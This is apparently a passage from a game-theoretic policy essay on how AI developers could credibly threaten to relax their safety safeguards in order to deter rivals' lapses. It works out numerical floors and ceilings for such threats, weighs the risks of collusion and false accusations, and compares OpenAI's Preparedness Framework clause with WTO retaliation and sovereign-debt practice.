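Two designated punishers can also weaken the punishment without asking anyone. If the plan tells each of them to relax by 0.2, each gains 0.13. If they agree to relax by only 0.133, each gains 0.18, and the lapsed developer loses just 0.53, which is too little to deter it. The lapsed developer and the bystander would be happy with this as well. (Each punisher would individually prefer to relax by 0.4, so the plan also has to treat relaxing too much as a lapse.)

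Some coalitions are not a serious threat because each member would do better by breaking the agreement. Under the climate schemes with limited punishers, countries punish only when a single country has lapsed, so two developers that lapsed together would escape punishment. If both relaxed by 0.133, each would gain 0.18. But each would then do better by relaxing by 0.4, whatever its partner did, and if both did that, each would lose 0.53. A pair that can't trust each other would therefore gain nothing from the loophole. Economists' concept of coalition-proof equilibrium counts only group departures that no smaller group of the participants would want to abandon. Barrett mentions it as a possible requirement for treaties but notes that it raises technical problems in the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma.

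Another objection is that bystanders are punished as severely as the offender. During penance, both keep full safeguards, so both lose as many customers to the punisher and suffer the same harm. In the climate example with three chosen punishers, the offender and the six bystanders each get 4 instead of 7. The lapse had also already harmed the bystanders.

Bystanders also lose when the punisher relaxes its safeguards, so they have a reason to undermine the punishment even if the punisher can't be pressured. If the developers can pay each other, the lapsed developer and the two bystanders could offer the punisher 0.8 to keep its safeguards. With an equal split, each would pay 0.27 instead of losing 1.33. The lapsed developer would then keep two-thirds of the 0.8 it gained from its lapse. To preserve deterrence, the bystanders would have to refuse to contribute, although contributing would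 spare them most of their loss.

For emissions, one proposed punishment may avoid much of this. Fujita and Takashima describe a proposal by Heitzig and colleagues in which a country that has cut its emissions too little must make larger cuts later, while the others cut less by the same amount. Total cuts stay the same, and a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so bystanders needn't suffer from extra pollution. AI safeguards don't work like this, because extra monitoring at one developer doesn't make another developer's model any harder to misuse.

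The designated punisher's gain gives it a reason to make false accusations. A real lapse leaves the punisher worse off overall, since it loses 1.33 first and gains back only 0.8 later. But if it can persuade the others that a rival has lapsed when none has, it gains 0.8 while everyone else loses. Such an accusation could be difficult to refute, because outsiders can hardly check a developer's safeguards. The developers would need someone other than the punisher to decide whether a lapse had occurred.

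If the punisher were chosen by lot after each lapse, which might seem fairer, the three wronged developers would all agree to forgive the lapse before the draw. Each would have a one-in-three chance of gaining 0.8 and a two-in-three chance of losing 1.33, for an average loss of 0.62. To avoid this, the relaxation could be at most 0.089, the same limit as when all three punish. A relaxation that small by a single punisher would be far too weak to deter anybody.

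The developers would therefore have to decide in advance who may punish whom. They could take turns punishing, or leave it to whichever developer the lapse had hurt most, if they could agree on how to measure the harm.

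## How large a relaxation a clause should threaten

A relaxation clause must also specify how far the punisher may relax its safeguards. A lapsed developer can tolerate a very small relaxation, and the punisher would rather call off a very large one. For two developers with penance as the punishment, the model gives numerical lower and upper limits on the relaxation.

### The ceiling and the floor

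During penance, the lapsed developer keeps full safeguards while the wronged one relaxes its own by r. The wronged developer gains gr in competition and loses kr²/2 through harm. It has no reason to forgive unless the harm outweighs the gain, so the threat is renegotiation-proof only if r is at most 2g/k. With g = 4 and k = 10, this ceiling is 0.8. Full relaxation (r = 1) exceeds it, so both developers would agree to call it off.

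The floor depends on what the lapsed developer can get by refusing to restore its safeguards. Its best relaxation is g/k = 0.4, whatever the other developer does, and this brings it g²/(2k) = 0.8 per period. The wronged developer's relaxation costs it gr + kr²/2. Refusing has to leave it worse off than mutual restraint, so

gr + kr²/2 > g²/(2k)

This holds if r is greater than (√2 − 1)g/k, or about 0.166. If the wronged developer relaxed by only 0.1, the lapsed developer would lose 0.45 but still be 0.35 ahead in every period, so it could profitably stay relaxed forever. Both limits follow from the two conditions in Farrell and Maskin's Theorem 1.

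If the relaxation is between 0.4 and 0.8, the wronged developer still gains from penance, but less than it would at 0.4. If it relaxes by 0.6, it gains 0.6 and the lapsed developer loses 4.2. If it relaxes by 0.4, it gains 0.8 and the lapsed developer loses 2.4. After a lapse, both would therefore agree to reduce the relaxation from 0.6 to 0.4. The weak test does not detect this, because a plan that threatens 0.6 need not contain a continuation with 0.4. The strong test does if δ is at least 1/3, because a plan that threatens 0.4 then passes the weak test.

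A threat above 0.4 is also odd because the wronged developer would prefer to relax by only 0.4, so the lapsed developer would have to punish it for being too lenient. A company seems unlikely to publish such a rule.

Strictly applied, the strong test also rejects 0.4, since both developers would prefer a slight permanent relaxation to one period of penance. If they are very patient, probably no plan passes, for the same reason as in Farrell and Maskin's example of price competition. But 0.4 is still a useful practical limit, because two companies could easily agree to a smaller relaxation over the same period. A slight permanent advantage for one company would be much harder to negotiate and check.

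The floor of 0.166 applies to extremely patient developers. Others give less weight to a punishment that comes one period later, so it has to be larger. One period of penance deters a lapse if r is at least (g/k)(√(1 + 1/δ) − 1):

| Discount factor δ | Smallest r that deters | Wronged developer's gain from penance | Harm to each developer from penance |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 1 | 0.166 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
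| 0.9 | 0.181 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.223 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.293 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| 1/3 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.580 | 0.64 | 1.68 |
| 1/8 | 0.8 | 0 | 3.20 |

Below 1/8, no relaxation under the ceiling deters a lapse. Between 1/8 and 1/3, only a relaxation above 0.4 does, and the developers probably wouldn't carry it out. After a lapse, both would be better off with a relaxation of 0.4 that one time, and if they expect this, a developer gains by lapsing.

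Nobody can measure r directly, so the limits are easier to use as a share of the rival's own relaxation. The rival's most profitable relaxation is g/k. The wronged developer should threaten at least 41% of that, or 45% at δ = 0.9, and at most all of it. Suppose the rival released a model early by skipping ten weeks of tests, which was the most profitable amount to skip, and harm grows with the square of the weeks skipped. At δ = 0.9, the wronged developer could then credibly threaten to skip between about four and a half and ten weeks of its own testing.

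### Why a longer penance is no substitute

Making penance milder and longer can reduce harm, because harm grows with the square of the relaxation, but the lapsed developer may then refuse to comply. At δ = 0.9, two periods with r = 0.12 would cause slightly less harm than one period with r = 0.181, and a lapsed developer that complied would lose more than it had gained from the lapse. It wouldn't comply, though, because it could get 0.25 in every period by staying relaxed, which is more than it would get from mutual restraint.

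A longer penance even makes refusal more attractive, as noted earlier, because it delays the return to mutual restraint. For a relaxation of any size r, the lapsed developer complies with a penance of T periods only if

δ^T (gr + kr²/2) ≥ g²/(2k)

At δ = 0.9, the smallest relaxation that works rises from 0.181 for one period to 0.198 for two, 0.236 for four and 0.387 for ten. Four periods at 0.236 cause almost seven times as much total harm as one period at 0.181. A wronged developer might want a longer penance as compensation, but doesn't need one to deter a lapse it notices within a period.

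### Greater danger and unequal stakes

Both limits are inversely proportional to k, the developers' stake in the harm. If models become twice as dangerous to the developers, so k rises from 10 to 20, the floor falls from 0.166 to 0.083 and the ceiling from 0.8 to 0.4. A clause threatening a fixed relaxation of 0.5 would be credible under the weak test before the change but not after.

This matters because the danger is growing. According to OpenAI, Astra can find new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human guidance if it has suitable tools and access. A clause written for weaker models may now threaten too large a relaxation. A clause that sets the response as a share of the rival's relaxation adjusts automatically, because the rival's most profitable lapse shrinks at the same rate. More intense competition raises both limits,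 which are proportional to g.

So far, both developers have had the same stake. If their stakes differ, the ceiling falls as the punisher's stake rises, and the floor rises as the lapsed developer's stake falls. Once the punisher's stake is more than 2(√2 + 1), or about 4.83, times the lapsed developer's, the ceiling is below the floor and no size of relaxation works. If the punisher also won't go beyond the relaxation that suits it best, the limit on this ratio is half that, about 2.41.

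For example, suppose a careful developer has k = 50 and its rival has k = 10. The careful developer would rather forgive a lapse than relax by more than 0.16, but the rival can tolerate a relaxation of up to 0.166, so no credible threat deters it. The rival can credibly threaten any relaxation from 0.033 to 0.8, but it hardly needs to, because the careful developer could gain at most 0.16 per period by lapsing. The most safety-minded developer therefore has the weakest threat, although it probably has the strongest wish to deter others. Demanding a fine wouldn't solve this, because the developer would have to enforce the fine with the same threat.

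The figure of 4.83 assumes that the lapsed developer wouldn't want to relax completely, but it would if its k were below 4. A developer that sees no danger (k = 0) relaxes completely and gains 4 per period. Penance can't deter such a developer, because only complete relaxation in response would cancel that gain, and a punisher with k = 10 would not relax beyond 0.8.

A careful developer could do better by choosing which safeguards to relax. At δ = 0.9, the lapsed developer has to lose about 0.89 during penance, whether through competition or through harm. An earlier release may take many customers from it while adding little danger, whereas weaker protection against theft of the model might add a lot of danger and take hardly any customers. By relaxing only safeguards of the first kind, the punisher lowers its own k for the purpose of penance and raises its ceiling. But if a safeguard loses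 a developer a lot of business and prevents little harm, the developer should perhaps have dropped it anyway.

### Harm to the public and false alarms

Neither limit takes account of harm to the public. Some threats will fail to deter and some accusations will be false, and the public will bear the harm when developers relax their safeguards in response. This omission would matter little if a threat were certain to deter and nobody made mistakes, because no developer would ever carry it out.

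This is a reason to threaten a relaxation near the floor. If harm to the public also grows with the square of the relaxation, a penance at 0.4 causes about 5.8 times as much harm as one at 0.166, and a penance at 0.8 causes about 23 times as much. At δ = 0.9, the smallest penance that deters adds about a fifth to the harm from the lapse itself, whereas a penance at 0.4 doubles it.

It would be unwise to threaten only the smallest relaxation that seems enough to deter a lapse, though, because nobody knows g and k exactly. Suppose a developer threatens 0.181 because it believes that g is 4, but g is really 5. Deterrence then requires at least 0.226, so the rival lapses, and the public suffers both the lapse and the penance. A somewhat larger threat is safer if it makes a lapse much less likely.

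False alarms are another reason to keep the relaxation small. An innocent developer that has to do penance loses 0.89 if r is 0.181 and 2.4 if r is 0.4. In both cases, the relaxation endangers the public for no reason.

However, unreliable detection also raises the smallest relaxation that deters. Suppose the others notice a real lapse with probability p and wrongly see one with probability q. Lapsing then raises a developer's chance of having to do penance by only p − q, so δ(p − q) replaces δ in the formula. With δ = 0.9, p = 0.8 and q = 0.1, the smallest relaxation that deters is 0.243 instead of 0.181. If p − q is below about 0.37, no relaxation up to 0.4 is enough. Worse detection therefore requires a larger threat, and developers would also carry it out against innocent rivals more often. Better monitoring of rivals' safeguards improves deterrence and reduces these mistakes, while a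 larger threat only improves deterrence.

### How OpenAI's conditions compare

OpenAI's clause doesn't state a size, but it limits the size by requiring OpenAI to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. This limit is sensible if it refers to the rival's safeguards during the lapse. A lapse benefits the rival only if r is below 0.8, so a response smaller than the lapse always stays under the ceiling. If the rival has relaxed by 0.4 and δ = 0.9, OpenAI could relax by anything from 0.181 to just under 0.4. But the wording more naturally refers to the rival's current safeguards, in which case OpenAI can't relax at all once the rival has restored them.

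The condition that OpenAI must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm may limit its response to less than the floor. In the model, a penance at the floor adds about 17% to the harm that the lapse has already caused, and at δ = 0.9 the smallest effective penance adds about 21%. If OpenAI counts any addition above 10% as meaningful, it can relax by at most 0.126, which is too little to deter any rival, however patient. The condition is even harder to meet during penance. OpenAI's contribution looks small beside the high risk that exists while the rival is still relaxed, but after the rival has restored its safeguards, most of the remaining risk may come from OpenAI.

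OpenAI's legal commitments could be stricter still. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers material risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, a far lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework sets for severe harm. A relaxation could seem harmless under the Preparedness Framework but still be significant under the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The latter's sections on accepting and reducing risk also make no exception for a rival's lapse.

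It is also hard to say what level of safeguards OpenAI would be relaxing from. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI chooses how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what threshold it must meet. That measure could be a natural unit for a relaxation clause. For example, OpenAI could say that a monitor that normally has to catch 99% of dangerous requests would have to catch only 97% during penance. But the framework gives only examples of safeguards, which OpenAI says aren't a definitive checklist.

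Critics have made a similar point about the whole Preparedness Framework. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds the new version clearer than its predecessor but "not much of a commitment" in substance, because the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) go further, arguing in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that it guarantees no risk-mitigation practices. If so, a rival can't tell how much protection OpenAI would normally provide, and so can't tell how much it threatens to remove.

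OpenAI's promise to acknowledge an adjustment publicly is useful, but the acknowledgment comes only when OpenAI makes the adjustment. For the threat to deter a lapse, the rival has to know the size of the response beforehand.

The most important omission is a term requiring the rival to restore its safeguards first. Lending to governments offers a model for such a term, because no court can force a government to repay. *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter* (Kletzer and Wright, 1998) analyses a country that borrows in bad years and repays in good ones. If either side misses a payment, the other briefly stops paying too. Normal payments resume as soon as the defaulter makes a payment large enough to give the other side the gains from resuming them. This punishment is as effective as cutting off payments for ever, and neither side can gain from renegotiating it without hurting the other.

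Instead of making that payment, an AI developer that had lapsed would keep full safeguards while its rival relaxed. A clause like this would let the lapsed developer end the punishment by its own conduct. Once a rival had verifiably restored its safeguards, the clause could allow OpenAI to keep its own lower for one generation of models, by no more than about half of what the rival had given up. OpenAI would have to replace the condition about staying more protective and explain why the added risk was acceptable. It could do so, or drop the threat, in the rewrite of the framework that Constantin reported in August 2026.

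### Retaliation at the World Trade Organization

Under the World Trade Organization's Dispute Settlement Understanding, retaliation must be equivalent to the harm that a violation causes the complaining country. If a country loses a dispute and doesn't change the offending policy in time, the complaining country may ask for permission to withdraw trade concessions, usually by raising tariffs. If the two disagree about the amount of retaliation, arbitrators decide.

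In the model, the wronged developer loses 2.4 from a lapse of 0.4, and the lapsed developer loses the same from a penance of 0.4. So when both have the same stake, an equivalent response is a relaxation of the same size and duration. If the rival has chosen its most profitable lapse, this is the largest response that the two wouldn't agree to reduce. The response is also smaller for smaller lapses. At δ = 0.9, it deters every lapse above about 0.04, and a developer gains little from a smaller one.

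An equivalent response to a small lapse can be below the floor of 0.166 and still work. If the lapsed developer refused a mild penance by relaxing its safeguards by 0.4, it would commit a larger lapse and face a penance of 0.4. The floor therefore applies only to the harshest penance in the plan, and a clause can include milder ones for minor lapses.

Equivalence works much worse when the developers' stakes differ. In the earlier example, the careful developer with k = 50 loses 5.6 from a lapse of 0.4. To impose an equal loss on a rival with k = 10, it would have to relax by 0.73, but it would rather forgive the lapse than relax by more than 0.16. Small economies have a similar problem at the WTO, because tariffs on imports from a large trading partner may hurt them more than they hurt the partner.

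WTO retaliation is also a poor model for penance because of its timing. A country may retaliate only while the violation continues, and it normally receives nothing for the harm it suffered before the violator complied. The violator can therefore break the rules for years, comply at the last moment and escape retaliation, just as a developer could lapse briefly under OpenAI's clause without penalty.

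Two other features of the WTO system would be useful for AI developers. Someone other than the injured country decides whether there was a violation and how much retaliation is allowed, which reduces the danger of false or exaggerated accusations. A country is also supposed to retaliate first in the sector where the violation occurred, and may turn to others only if that isn't practicable or effective. OpenAI's clause similarly allows it to relax only in the capability area concerned. This protects the public from wider relaxation, but if OpenAI doesn't compete much with the rival in that area, even the largest permitted response may be too small.

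### What the model leaves out

The ceiling depends on the assumption that each further step of relaxation does more harm than the last. If harm instead rose in proportion to r, a developer that gained from a small relaxation would gain more from a large one. There would still be a floor, but no ceiling below wholesale relaxation. Some safeguards may not be divisible into steps. Once somebody has stolen a model, it makes little difference whether the developer had removed half of the model's security or all of it.

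The model also assumes that a competitive lead disappears once both developers have the same safeguards. If half of any lead instead carries over from each period to the next, then at δ = 0.9 a lead is worth about 1.8 times as much, which has the same effect as raising g from 4 to 7.3. The smallest relaxation that deters rises from 0.181 to 0.329. The punisher would then benefit even from wholesale relaxation, so longer-lasting leads make both lapses and credible punishments more dangerous.

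A lead might also grow by itself, for example if the leader's models speed up its research. OpenAI's framework tracks self-improvement partly because it could cause a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities". A penance that starts one period after the lapse might then be too late to make up for it.

The race may also end. If each generation of models has a 40% chance of ending it, δ can't be above 0.6, and the smallest relaxation that deters is at least 0.253. With a 70% chance, it is at least 0.433, which is probably more than the developers would carry out. If they knew which generation would be the last, no threat would work. Both would relax in that generation, because nobody could punish them afterwards. They would then have nothing to lose by relaxing in the generation before it, and so on back to the first.

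Finally, the main calculation assumes that the wronged developer notices a lapse within one period. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes a starting point for shared safety standards. Such standards might make lapses easier to identify, but some could still remain hidden for several periods, and the lapsed developer gains 0.8 in each of them. A longer penance then does help, as long as the others can see at once whether the lapsed developer is complying with it. At δ = 0.9, the smallest relaxation that deters is:

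| Periods before the others notice the lapse | With one period of penance | With a penance as long as the lapse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.181 | 0.181 |
| 2 | 0.332 | 0.198 |
| 3 | 0.469 | 0.216 |
| 4 | 0.599 | 0.236 |

If a lapse can stay hidden for three or more periods, a single period of penance would have to be larger than the developers are likely to carry out. The penance can stay close to the original floor if it lasts as long as the lapse did. But someone would then have to establish when the lapse began, and the developer that lapsed, which knows best, would have an incentive to give a date later than the true one.
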